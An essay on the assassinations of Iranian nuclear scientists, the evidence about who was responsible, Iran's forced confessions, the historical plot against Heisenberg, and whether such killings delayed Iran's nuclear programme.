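# Targeted killings of Iranian nuclear scientists and the coercion of researchers as a way to enforce limits on technology

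## What does it mean to enforce a limit on technology against the people who do the research?

Between 2010 and 2020, assassins killed at least five scientists connected with Iran's nuclear programme. Most analysts attribute the killings to Israel, whose leaders believed that Iran was working towards a nuclear bomb. Israel did not acknowledge them at the time. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark estimate in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* that Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists at the start of a 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. This time Israel claimed responsibility at once.

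States try to hold back a rival's technology by putting pressure on the people who understand it. Killing them is the extreme form of this pressure, but states also use milder forms. To understand the Iranian case, readers need to know what Iran had promised and what other states suspected it of doing.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the uranium

Iran has promised not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. All other members have made the same promise except the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which count as nuclear-weapon states. Iran and the other non-nuclear-weapon states keep the right to nuclear power and peaceful nuclear research.

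The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance with the treaty. The IAEA explains that it is not a party to the treaty, but that every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with it. Safeguards are a kind of audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit, measure and compare. According to NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security, safeguards aim to detect any diversion of material to weapons in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors cannot confiscate anything or arrest anyone. If they find a problem, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A set of agreed limits like this one, with means of checking and enforcing them, is called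 a restraint regime.

Much of the inspectors' work concerns enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), while weapons-grade uranium is at about 90%. Most of the work of making bomb material is already done by the time a plant has made reactor fuel. If 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include 7 of uranium-235, and the process loses none of the 7, reaching 4.5% means removing about 845 of the other atoms. Going on to 60% removes some 144 more, and going from 60% to 90% removes only four.

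Before the bombing of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

Somebody would still have to design the weapon. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised programme to do so, the Amad Plan, until 2003, when it scaled back and reorganised the work. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that some weapons-related work had continued after 2003, but that it had no credible sign of any after 2009. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led the Amad Plan, went on to head SPND, an Iranian defence research organisation that Western and Israeli officials regard as the plan's successor. He was killed in November 2020, the last of the scientists to die in that decade's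 killings.

Iran has always denied seeking a bomb. Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader until the US and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 killed him, said repeatedly that Islam forbade nuclear weapons. Israeli leaders did not believe these denials. Iran had begun its enrichment programme in secret, its leaders spoke openly of Israel's disappearance, and it armed Hamas and Hezbollah, which fought Israel from Gaza and Lebanon. Israel is also small enough that a few nuclear explosions could end it as a country.

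Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, took a position in between in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*. He judged from the public evidence that Iran wanted a latent capability, meaning it would be able to build a bomb but would leave its nuclear status ambiguous. If he was right, the scientists were working to give Iran the option of building a bomb, and the NPT does not clearly forbid having that option.

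A government that fears for its country's survival may give little weight to doubts about its intelligence. In *Overview*, a survey of such killings for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Tobey (2020) argues that when the harm from doing nothing looks infinite, reasonable doubts about the quality of intelligence may seem irrelevant, and acting will nearly always look better.

### From a name on a list to a killing

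Jordan and Whitlark define "scientist targeting" as a state capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They have gathered nearly 100 instances dating back to 1944. States also use gentler means that this definition excludes.

The mildest form of coercion is publicity. A government or the UN puts a scientist's name on a sanctions list and freezes his assets, as the Security Council did with Iranian weapons researchers from 2006. Threats are more severe. Some are only verbal, like the warnings reportedly sent during Operation Damocles, Israel's 1960s campaign against German rocket engineers in Egypt. Others involve violence. In 1980 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his firm to warn Europeans who were helping Iraq's nuclear project. Travel bans, which the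 Security Council made binding for listed Iranians in 2010, injure nobody but cut researchers off from colleagues abroad. Detention and abduction take the researcher away altogether. The most severe form is targeted killing, the deliberate killing of a chosen individual by a state or its agents.

The nuclear engineer Fereydoon Abbasi was subjected to several of these measures. The Security Council put him on its sanctions list in 2007, a bomb wounded him in 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025. In 2011, as head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, he complained to the IAEA's general conference that UN and European sanctions papers had contained the names and addresses of the murdered scientists, and he called on the agency to clear its name. Tobey says the charge against the agency was made without evidence. Still, a sanctions list publicly identifies who matters to a programme, and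 a scientist named on it cannot know who else will use it.

In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Hecker and Milani point out that these scientists have also faced intimidation and prison from their own government over four decades. Fear of a foreign attack can also lead a state to restrict its own researchers. In 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission worried that the Soviet Union might kidnap or kill American nuclear scientists at conferences in Europe. Wellerstein describes its alarm over a Copenhagen meeting on quantum physics, which was not a secret subject, because the hosts had invited nearly two dozen people with high-level clearances. The commission decided that if too many of them tried to go, it would have the State Department stop them from travelling.

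### Removing a skill, frightening others, punishing a breach

A state that attacks a scientist may want to remove a skill from the programme, to frighten other people out of it, or to punish a breach of the rules. Defenders of the practice tend not to distinguish these aims, although a killing that serves one may be useless for another.

An attack on a researcher removes a skill from a programme only if none of his colleagues have it. Such a skill is often tacit knowledge, which is gained by practice and cannot be fully written down. To identify who has it, the attacker needs to know the programme almost as well as an insider does. Tobey adds that past achievements are a poor guide, because the attacker must predict who will be able to solve problems that have not come up yet. Rank is also a poor guide, because the technicians who run the machines in a mature programme may be the hardest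 people to replace.

The choice of victim matters much less when the aim is to frighten researchers. Killing a junior lecturer works as well as killing a director, provided that others in the same line of work hear of his death and identify with him. Fear can also deter people abroad, such as the European suppliers whom the 1980 bombing was supposed to warn.

Punishment requires a rule, a finding that this person broke it, and a way for everybody else to learn what the penalty was for. Tobey counts deniability among the few advantages of assassination, since it may lower the risk of retaliation. But an attacker who denies the killing can hardly announce what the victim did wrong, so an Iranian physicist in 2011 could only guess what he had to stop doing to be safe.

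### Why the word "enforcement" is in dispute

Broadly, enforcement is any action that penalises breaking a limit or makes it impossible, whether or not a treaty or an international body authorises it. The killings can qualify. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran carried on, so Tobey could describe the programme as violating international law. In 2015 an agreement known as the JCPOA gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on enrichment. The United States left it in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, so there was again a limit to enforce when Fakhrizadeh died.

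Diplomats and lawyers often use "enforcement" more narrowly, to mean measures that an agreed body takes, under agreed rules, against a party that has accepted those rules. No international body authorised the killings. The Board of Governors and the Security Council dealt with Iran's case for years through inspections, resolutions and sanctions. The preamble of the NPT, in the text that the United Nations (2010) issued for a review conference, recalls that states must refrain from the threat or use of force against one another.

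That official route is still in use, and it is slow. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany used an IAEA board meeting to press Iran to readmit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. The United States had carried out part of the bombing. Iran has told the agency that it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, and some of its politicians want to go further, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports.

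Israel's standing to enforce the limit is also open to objection. It has never joined the NPT and almost certainly has nuclear weapons, so it would be holding Iran to a promise that Israel itself has declined to make. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a state that never signed a treaty can still be harmed when the treaty fails, and every state has a right of self-defence. But self-defence is a separate justification with its own conditions, and an Israeli government that appealed to it would not need to claim that it was enforcing anything.

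The NPT binds states, so a professor cannot breach it. Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, killed in January 2010, was a professor of physics. Majid Shahriari, killed that November, taught nuclear engineering. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, killed in June 2025, was a theoretical physicist who ran a large university. Teaching and publishing physics is lawful work. Some of these men may also have worked on weapons, and whoever ordered their deaths presumably thought so, but no court examined the evidence first.

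### The plot against Heisenberg

The idea of attacking nuclear scientists is older than nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1942, Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, physicists who had left Europe for the United States, feared that Werner Heisenberg was building an atomic bomb for Hitler. Heisenberg was the most eminent physicist still working in Germany. Weisskopf wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work on the American bomb, that the best thing would be to have Heisenberg kidnapped in Switzerland.

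Officials at first ignored the suggestion. According to Tobey, who draws on the historian Thomas Powers, a sketch revived it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the sketch with him when he escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. Heisenberg had given it to him two years earlier. Bohr thought it showed a weapon, though it most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer gave a formal assurance that it did not show a workable bomb. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, spent two days on a train with Bohr that December and came away convinced that he had to act.

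By February 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, was planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland, fly him out, and parachute with him into the Mediterranean to meet a submarine. If the Germans were about to catch the party, the agents were to kill Heisenberg. The OSS could not find him and put the plan aside.

The evidence that year suggested that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher who had joined the OSS, went to Italy to question physicists, who suspected that Germany would need at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover* reports that Alsos, the Allied mission that investigated German science, was also finding little to worry about. But Heisenberg was still at large, and when the OSS learned that he would lecture in Zurich,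 it sent Berg.

Berg sat in the lecture hall on 18 December 1944 with a pistol in his pocket. On the usual account, he was to shoot Heisenberg if he heard any sign that Germany was close to a bomb, and the decision was his alone. He had no formal education in physics and his German was rusty. Smithsonian magazine suggests that he probably went by the faces of the scientists around him, none of whom looked alarmed. He did not shoot, and at a dinner later that week he heard Heisenberg lament that Germany was going to lose the war. American interest in killing Heisenberg then ended.

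Snopes, relying on a review of Nicholas Dawidoff's biography of Berg, cautions that nobody knows for sure that assassination was a critical part of his mission. There is better evidence that the information behind the mission was poor. Several scientists on the American project had studied with or under Heisenberg, yet they overestimated his role. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping might have made some sense when he and Weisskopf proposed it, but none in 1944: "By that time, we knew pretty well that not much was going on." The plan was also meant to win a wartime race rather than enforce a limit, since no limit on atomic weapons had been agreed and the Americans were building a bomb themselves.

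Groves took the danger seriously enough to give bodyguards to about half a dozen of his own scientists. Yet Wellerstein could find at most one nuclear scientist whom a state had assassinated during the Cold War, the head of Iraq's programme, whom an unknown killer beat to death in a Paris hotel in 1980. He found it hard to explain why states had usually spared scientists, and he worried that once one state started killing them, others would do the same.

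The question now arises for AI because governments see the most capable systems as a matter of national security, and no treaty limits them. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Such a bid depends on chips, data centres, and researchers whose skills are hard to replace.

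## What happened to Iran's nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and who was responsible?

On 12 January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a 51-year-old professor of physics at the University of Tehran, as he left home for work. He specialised in quantum field theory, which has little direct use in building a bomb, and his friends knew him as a political moderate. The government called him a nuclear scientist but denied that Iran's Atomic Energy Organization employed him, according to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*, a chronology of attacks attributed to Israel. State media blamed Israel and the United States. Others at first suspected Iranian hardliners of killing him because he was a reformist, according to The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* (2018). Anonymous Iranian and Western intelligence sources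 later said he had been important in a nuclear research programme run by the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force.

Two attacks followed on the same day that November. A bomb killed Majid Shahriari, who taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University, in his car and wounded his wife. A second bomb wounded Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, the engineer whom the Security Council had sanctioned in 2007, and his wife. The head of the Atomic Energy Organization said Shahriari had been involved in one of Iran's biggest nuclear projects but did not name it. Local media described Abbasi-Davani as one of the few Iranians who could separate isotopes, a key step in enriching uranium.

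In July 2011 gunmen shot dead Darioush Rezaeinejad, a 35-year-old postgraduate in electrical engineering, and wounded his wife, shortly after the couple had collected their daughter from kindergarten. State media first announced the death of a physics professor called Darious Rezaei, then corrected this to Rezaeinejad, a student of electronics. A deputy interior minister said that he had nothing to do with the nuclear programme. A foreign official and a former UN nuclear inspector alleged that he was working on high-voltage switches, which start the explosions that trigger a nuclear warhead. Such switches also have civilian uses, so working on them would not by itself show that he was developing weapons. His widow, Shoreh Pirani, later said that he had belonged to the nuclear programme and had received anonymous threats.

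A bomb attached to their car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan and his driver on 11 January 2012. Iran identified Ahmadi Roshan, a chemical engineering graduate, as a supervisor at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Published accounts of his job concern enrichment rather than weapon design. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching, but IAEA inspectors were visiting Natanz.

### What Iran's own files add

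In January 2018 Mossad agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole part of Iran's archive on the Amad Plan. They took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, about a fifth of the archive by Israeli estimates, according to *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn, Tobey and colleagues, 2019). The researchers reviewed a selection of the papers and concluded, in the 2021 version, that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and to test one underground.

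The archive also contains evidence about individual scientists, which *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* uses to reconstruct several careers. The paper, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, quotes from the minutes of meetings that the Amad Plan's technical committee held over eight days in August and September 2003. The committee had orders to shrink the project but keep its people and its ability to build a weapon. It therefore divided the work into a covert part and an overt part, which universities and institutes could do under an innocent description.

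Abbasi-Davani urged his colleagues to keep overt and covert work apart. A speaker called Majid explained that overt work was anything that could pass as part of some other activity, "so that we would have an excuse for them." A speaker called Masoud said that neutron research had to be concealed: "Neutron activities are sensitive, and we have no explanation for them." The research was sensitive because a nuclear weapon needs a burst of neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction.

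The institute identifies the two speakers as Majid Shahriari and Masoud Alimohammadi. If it is right, the professor whom Iran mourned as an academic had helped to decide how to hide a weapons project. But when the institute first published the minutes, it wrote in its *Summary of Report Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* that it did not know whether Majid was Shahriari, and it called the other man only "a Dr. Masoud". The identification is plausible because the institute also places both men in the 1990s group, with Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani, that drew up a plan for Iran's nuclear industry, but it still relies on matching first names that are common in Iran.

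There is more evidence about Shahriari. In 2012, six years before the raid on the warehouse, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, citing intelligence sources, reported that he and Abbasi-Davani had been partly responsible for the neutron detectors in an experiment at the Parchin military site. The experiment tested the component that supplies the burst of neutrons. The evidence against Abbasi-Davani is the strongest of the three. The minutes give his surname, and a memorandum from 2000 discusses his proposal for choosing an underground test site. He later said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

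These papers reached the public through an interested party. The institute says in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* that it obtained them from the media and in interviews with senior Israeli intelligence officials. The meetings they record took place more than six years before the first killing. The papers are therefore good evidence that some of the victims had worked on a bomb, but much weaker evidence of what those men were doing in 2010. Whoever chose the victims that year did not have the stolen archive and must have relied on other intelligence.

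The minutes, as the institute quotes them, provide no evidence that the other two, Rezaeinejad and Ahmadi Roshan, worked on weapons. Rezaeinejad was only about 27 in 2003. The case that he worked on weapons still depends on unnamed officials, one former inspector and, in part, his widow. No comparable evidence about Ahmadi Roshan is public.

### The pause after 2012

Nearly nine years passed between Ahmadi Roshan's death and the next killing. The Iran Primer divides the sabotage attributed to Israel into two waves. The first ran from 2010 to 2012, before six world powers began nuclear diplomacy with Iran, and the second began in 2018, the year the United States left the JCPOA.

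In *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists* (CBS News, March 2014), Dan Raviv, a journalist and co-author of a history of Israeli intelligence, reported two reasons for the pause in the killings. Sources close to the Israeli agencies told him of pressure from the Obama administration, "more than a hint", to stop. Mossad officials had also decided that the campaign had become too dangerous, because they did not want Iran to capture and hang their best operatives. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had now ordered Mossad to look for evidence that Iran was cheating on the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. The National Interest mentions that the remaining targets may also have been too well guarded.

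The killings stopped almost two years before that interim agreement, so a wish to protect it cannot fully explain the halt, though Washington may well have wanted to keep talks possible. The risk to agents was clear before the agreement, since Iran hanged a man for Alimohammadi's murder in May 2012 and announced a wave of further arrests that summer. Both explanations come from anonymous officials, who would naturally prefer a story in which Mossad chose to stop. Iran claimed in 2015 to have foiled another attempt. No Israeli source appears to have confirmed this, but if it is true, the campaign had not completely ended.

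### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road about 40 miles east of Tehran. Of the five men, he had the best-documented connection with nuclear weapons, having led the Amad Plan and then its successor, SPND. Western writers often compared him to Robert Oppenheimer, but few people in Iran knew his name before the UN sanctioned him in 2007. His past is hardly disputed, but it is less clear what he was working on in 2020, 17 years after Iran scaled back the Amad Plan.

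Iranian officials kept changing their account of how he died. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, early reports described a truck full of explosives, several gunmen and a suicide attacker. Within days, the Revolutionary Guards said he was killed by a machine gun with a satellite-controlled "smart system" that used artificial intelligence. They said the gun left his wife, who was travelling with him, unharmed.

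Israeli journalists later gave a similar account. In June 2021, Ilana Dayan of Israel's Channel 12 interviewed Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of Mossad. Euronews' *Mossad's ex-chief hints Israel attacked Iran's nuclear assets* (2021) reports that Dayan described a remotely operated machine gun mounted on a pickup truck, which destroyed itself afterwards. TRT World's *Magnet bombs to missiles* (2025) reports that a Mossad team operated the gun from a command centre outside Iran.

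The two enemies' agreement about the weapon is some evidence for this version, but both had a reason to like it. For Iran's security services, losing a man under their protection to a futuristic machine was less embarrassing than letting a squad of gunmen escape. For Israel, the story advertised Mossad's reach. The public has seen no independent forensic evidence, and the finer details, especially the role of artificial intelligence, deserve some caution.

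### Five deaths, six, or more

The Iran Primer lists five nuclear scientists killed between 2010 and 2020: Alimohammadi, Shahriari, Rezaeinejad, Ahmadi Roshan and Fakhrizadeh. Five is the safest figure because nobody disputes that these men were murdered. It excludes Abbasi-Davani, who survived until June 2025.

Some lists include a sixth scientist, Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in Isfahan in January 2007. TRT World, which includes him, describes him as a nuclear physicist and an expert in electromagnetism. His death was initially attributed to gas poisoning. Within weeks Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, claimed that Mossad had killed him, which Mossad sources denied. The National Interest reports that the Iranian government also denied it, whereas TRT World says that Iranian intelligence was convinced Israel was responsible. Years later his sister claimed that the Revolutionary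 Guards had killed him for refusing to work on the nuclear programme. He may have died in an accident or been killed by Israel or Iran.

Hosseinpour's death probably accounts for most of the confusion over the number killed. Early in 2012 Tobey counted four violent deaths and one attempt since 2007, and the starting date suggests he included Hosseinpour. Raviv wrote in 2014 of "at least five" murdered scientists, when only four of the undisputed killings had happened. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six before June 2025 and puts them "mostly" in 2010 to 2012 and 2020, so one could have happened in another year.

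A total as high as ten since 2007 has to include people who were not nuclear scientists, or deaths in the 2025 war. In 2022, for example, an aerospace engineer and a geologist died within days of each other, reportedly from poisoned food, and Iranian officials blamed Israel. An engineer also died that May when drones hit a building at Parchin where the defence ministry had developed its own drones. These deaths are poor evidence about a campaign against nuclear scientists, though they may be part of the same covert conflict.

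### Iran's arrests and the forced confessions

Iran's investigators produced almost nothing of value as evidence of who was responsible, though they had the crime scenes, witnesses and suspects and should have been able to find out.

In January 2011 Iran arrested ten Iranians over Alimohammadi's death. One of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, a 24-year-old aspiring kick-boxer, said on television that Mossad had trained him and paid him $120,000. The broadcast came months before his trial, according to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2013). A court sentenced him to death that August, and Iran hanged him in May 2012. Anonymous sources in Israeli intelligence and American diplomacy have since told journalists that his confession was broadly true, The National Interest reports. That is possible, but a confession broadcast before trial is not a sound basis for a conviction.

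After his execution, the intelligence minister announced that everyone involved in the killings was in custody. In August 2012 state television showed a documentary, *Terror Club*, in which 12 more people, seven men and five women, confessed that Israel had hired them and trained them outside Tel Aviv. Amnesty International objected that the film contained no evidence that they had taken part in the killings. In March 2013 Tehran's prosecutor said that 18 people would soon stand trial.

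The trial never happened. By August 2014 the authorities had quietly released all of the accused, according to IranWire, a news site that covers Iran from abroad. One of them, Mazyar Ebrahimi, had sold sound and video equipment to the state broadcaster. He believes that a rival contractor was behind his arrest. Once safely in Europe, he said that interrogators in prison had beaten the soles of his feet with an electric cable until he agreed to confess. "They broke my foot. The beatings continued for seven months," he told the BBC, as The Algemeiner's *Former Iranian Prisoner* (2019) reports. On the day of the filming he could not walk, so two men carried him to a chair in front of the camera, where he repeated what they told him to say. He was released because of a power struggle between two of Iran's intelligence agencies.

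Another detainee, Nader Nouri Kohan, was supposed to play a senior Mossad officer called "Michael". He told IranWire that interrogators tortured him for five months and that he still refused to confess. He spent 25 months in prison.

The government more or less admitted the abuse in August 2019. Its spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said that some of the confessions had been true but that other cases had been handled unprofessionally, though not under the current administration, and that the victims had received compensation. He did not say which confessions he still believed. Iran International's *Iran's government confirms torture and forced confession claims* treats his statement as confirmation of Ebrahimi's story. Meanwhile, claims from *Terror Club* had spread to other accounts. The National Interest's history of the killings, first published the year before Ebrahimi spoke out, warns that Iranian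 forces use torture but also repeats the film's claim that the agents had spent 45 days training in Israel.

Later cases followed the same pattern. In October 2017 a court sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, a doctor who lectured at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, to death for allegedly helping Israel find the scientists who were killed. State television then broadcast a confession that his wife said interrogators had forced him to read, according to Reuters' *Iran airs ‘confessions’ of researcher facing death for spying*.

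In January 2023 state media published a video that linked Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister with British nationality, to Fakhrizadeh's death. *Iran's media tries to frame British-Iranian on death row* (Hawramy and Karim, 2023) points out that the video reportedly dated from his detention in 2019, the year before Fakhrizadeh died. Akbari denied spying. In late 2024 a court in the north-western city of Urmia sentenced three unnamed men to death for bringing equipment for the Fakhrizadeh attack into Iran, disguised as smuggled alcohol. The judiciary said at the time that the case was on appeal.

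### Who was responsible

Without the confessions, the case against Israel depends mainly on accounts from Israelis and Americans. Israel had a motive, and at the time it neither admitted nor quite denied the killings. After Rezaeinejad's death, Israeli government social media accounts indicated that they did not condemn the killings, whoever was behind them. Raviv stated in 2014 that Mossad had run an assassination campaign for several years. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman traced the campaign to a strategy that Tamir Pardo, then Mossad's deputy head, drew up in 2003. It combined sanctions, diplomacy, help for Iranian minorities and opposition groups, and the interception of nuclear equipment, with the killing of scientists as an unofficial addition.

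Yossi Cohen, the former Mossad chief, went further than any Israeli official had before. On camera, he confirmed that Mossad had watched Fakhrizadeh for years, though he did not claim responsibility for his death, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran blasts ex-Mossad chief for ‘threatening our nuclear scientists’* (2021). Dayan said in her commentary that Cohen had personally approved the whole campaign. Cohen also said that Israel sometimes offered a way out to scientists who were willing to change careers. Asked whether the scientists understood what would happen if they continued, he replied, "They see their friends." Israel's military censors, who must clear reports on security matters, apparently approved the interview. In September 2025, Cohen published a memoir, *The Sword of Freedom*, which gives further details of the Fakhrizadeh killing, The Jerusalem Post reports.

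A senior US official told CNN in 2020 that Israel was responsible for Fakhrizadeh's death, and American diplomatic sources had already attributed the earlier killings to Israel. These statements strengthen the case beyond Israel's own hints, which could have been a bluff, since a reputation for killing scientists would frighten them whether or not Israel was guilty.

Iran usually accused the United States as well, but Washington's denials are fairly credible. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have worked together on Stuxnet, the computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but in Bergman's account Israel alone planned the assassinations, and the CIA preferred not to know about them. American officials were reportedly angry when they learned that Israelis had posed as CIA agents to recruit Iranians in Pakistan. They also later pressed Israel to stop the killings, which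 a partner in them would be unlikely to do. This evidence doesn't rule out indirect help from American intelligence.

It is much harder to say who carried out the attacks. Raviv describes Israeli operatives working from safe houses inside Iran. Other anonymous sources say that Israel trained members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group, to carry them out, and both accounts may be true. Accounts also differ on whether one man or two attacked Rezaeinejad, and on where he was shot.

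No court outside Iran has tested any of this. Still, Israel was almost certainly responsible for killing Fakhrizadeh and very likely for killing the four men before him. Hosseinpour's death remains unexplained. In June 2025 the Israeli military published a list of 11 senior nuclear scientists it had killed in the war with Iran. Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the bomb in 2010, was first on the list.

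## Did the killings slow Iran's programme?

Israel wanted the killings to delay Iran's nuclear programme. ProPublica, which interviewed ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials, reports that the attacks of 2010 to 2012 were meant to deprive the programme of expertise and to discourage promising scientists from working on nuclear weapons. Five deaths were unlikely to end a programme that employed thousands of people, so their effect should be measured in months of delay, if they caused any.

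The boldest claim of success comes from Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA. In PBS News Hour's *The inside story of Israel's campaign of assassination*, a 2018 interview, Ronen Bergman recalled asking Hayden what had delayed Iran most. According to Bergman, Hayden answered that somebody had started killing the scientists. He said that Iran was building knowledge at Natanz and that there is only one way to destroy knowledge. Bergman reported no figure from him for the length of the delay. Hayden had also left the CIA in February 2009, eleven months before the first of the five killings, so he was judging the campaign from outside the government.

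Open Magazine's *Assassination or War?* quotes Bergman's book on a quarrel among Israel's leaders around 2011. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, decided that secret operations could no longer delay Iran effectively and that only heavy bombing would. Meir Dagan, who ran Mossad from 2002 to 2011, strongly disagreed and thought that killing key scientists was his most effective method. Netanyahu and Barak were arguing for an air attack, while Dagan was defending his own operations and trying to prevent a war.

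### How a death can cost time

The most obvious loss from the killings is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design relies so heavily on this knowledge that the world could in effect uninvent the weapons, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* If one generation of designers stopped passing on its skills, later designers would have to work much of it out again.

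That would take a very long break in the work, and five deaths in eleven years do not amount to one. Iran had also taken precautions, though probably for other reasons. In the Amad Plan minutes of 2003, a speaker told his colleagues to gather and document all their scientific records, adding, "We should not lose quality staff." Such measures would make the death of any one scientist matter less. If the Institute for Science and International Security has identified him correctly, the speaker was Masoud Alimohammadi, the first of the five men to die.

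Some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon cannot be written down, and a small group of people may have held it. In *We'll Go No More Enriching*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the defence analyst Dino Garner says Israeli intelligence concluded years ago that "possibly fewer than forty" people had the integrated knowledge to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. He means knowledge of how the explosives, the neutron source and the missile have to fit together, rather than mastery of one part. He gives no source for the number. He later places the knowledge specific to Iran's programme in "perhaps a dozen minds".

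Tobey, by contrast, writes that nuclear weapons programmes involve hundreds of key people. Both could be right, since a programme may need hundreds of specialists but only a few dozen people who understand the whole. Even if forty is correct, the killings up to 2020 removed at most five of them, and Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at an enrichment plant, was probably not in the group. If the forty had thirty-year careers, about fifteen would retire over the same eleven years. A murder does more damage than a retirement, because a retiring engineer can train his successor. But an organisation that already has to replace its retired engineers has some practice at filling gaps.

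Garner says that the losses of 2010 to 2012 "disrupted but did not cripple" the programme. He thinks Fakhrizadeh's death was different, because Fakhrizadeh had run the weapons work for about two decades and understood how every component fitted together.

Managers may be harder to replace than engineers. Dagan thought so, and gave Napoleon, Roosevelt and Churchill as examples of men few others could have replaced. But Tobey thinks the US Army could very likely have found another hard-driving manager if General Groves had died while running the American bomb programme.

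The known evidence from Iran after 2020 fits Tobey's view better. SPND, the organisation Fakhrizadeh had led, carried on without him. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected with it made at least two covert visits to Russian military research institutes in 2024, looking for laser technology that would help them simulate a nuclear implosion without a test. By February 2025, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, intelligence agencies had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists exploring a faster and cruder way to make a weapon. The trips to Russia could also mean that SPND lacked skills at home, but it may have lacked them while Fakhrizadeh was alive too.

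A killing can delay a programme even when the dead man is easy to replace. On the day Ahmadi Roshan died, Bergman said in PBS News Hour's *Who's Killing Iran's Nuclear Officials?* that Iran would have to screen its staff for informers and guard the surviving scientists, which would leave it less energy for the project. Six years later he said that these precautions alone had delayed the project by years. He offered no evidence for this in the interview, and it would be hard to credit the killings with the whole delay, because he was describing precautions against computer viruses as well as assassinations. Tobey counts the same precautions as a disadvantage for the attacker. Staff who believe that a leak could kill them will leak less, so the attacker may slow the programme and lose track of it at the same time.

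### How a programme makes up the loss

David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, agreed on the same programme as Bergman in January 2012 that the indirect effects were real and might cause some delays, but he did not think one death would have a big impact. He said thousands of people worked in the nuclear programme, including hundreds of professional scientists at Ahmadi Roshan's level. Press reports had described Ahmadi Roshan as a buyer of equipment, which Iran had to smuggle in because of sanctions. Albright did not know how good a smuggler he was, but said that losing a brilliant one might be significant, while Iran could easily replace an average one.

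Iran also trains replacements on a large scale. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* describes two well-funded universities that serve the armed forces, one of which enrols many students each year on scholarships from the Revolutionary Guards. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, the engineer who survived the 2010 bombing, said in April 2025 that nuclear knowledge was spread across universities and research centres throughout the country, not just in the Atomic Energy Organization. He had a reason to say so, since it might discourage further attacks, but he was himself an example, having taught physics for years and supervised many theses.

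A killing may also make a government want the weapon more. Albright, who opposed the killings, worried that they could corner Iran into deciding to build a bomb. Greater resolve can easily outweigh a loss of skill, because a programme that loses an engineer but gains a bigger budget may finish sooner.

### When a setback in design delays the bomb

Even if a killing sets the designers back, it may not delay the bomb. A country needs both weapons-grade uranium and a working warhead design. It can work on both at once, so the slower task determines when it gets a bomb. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for Iran.

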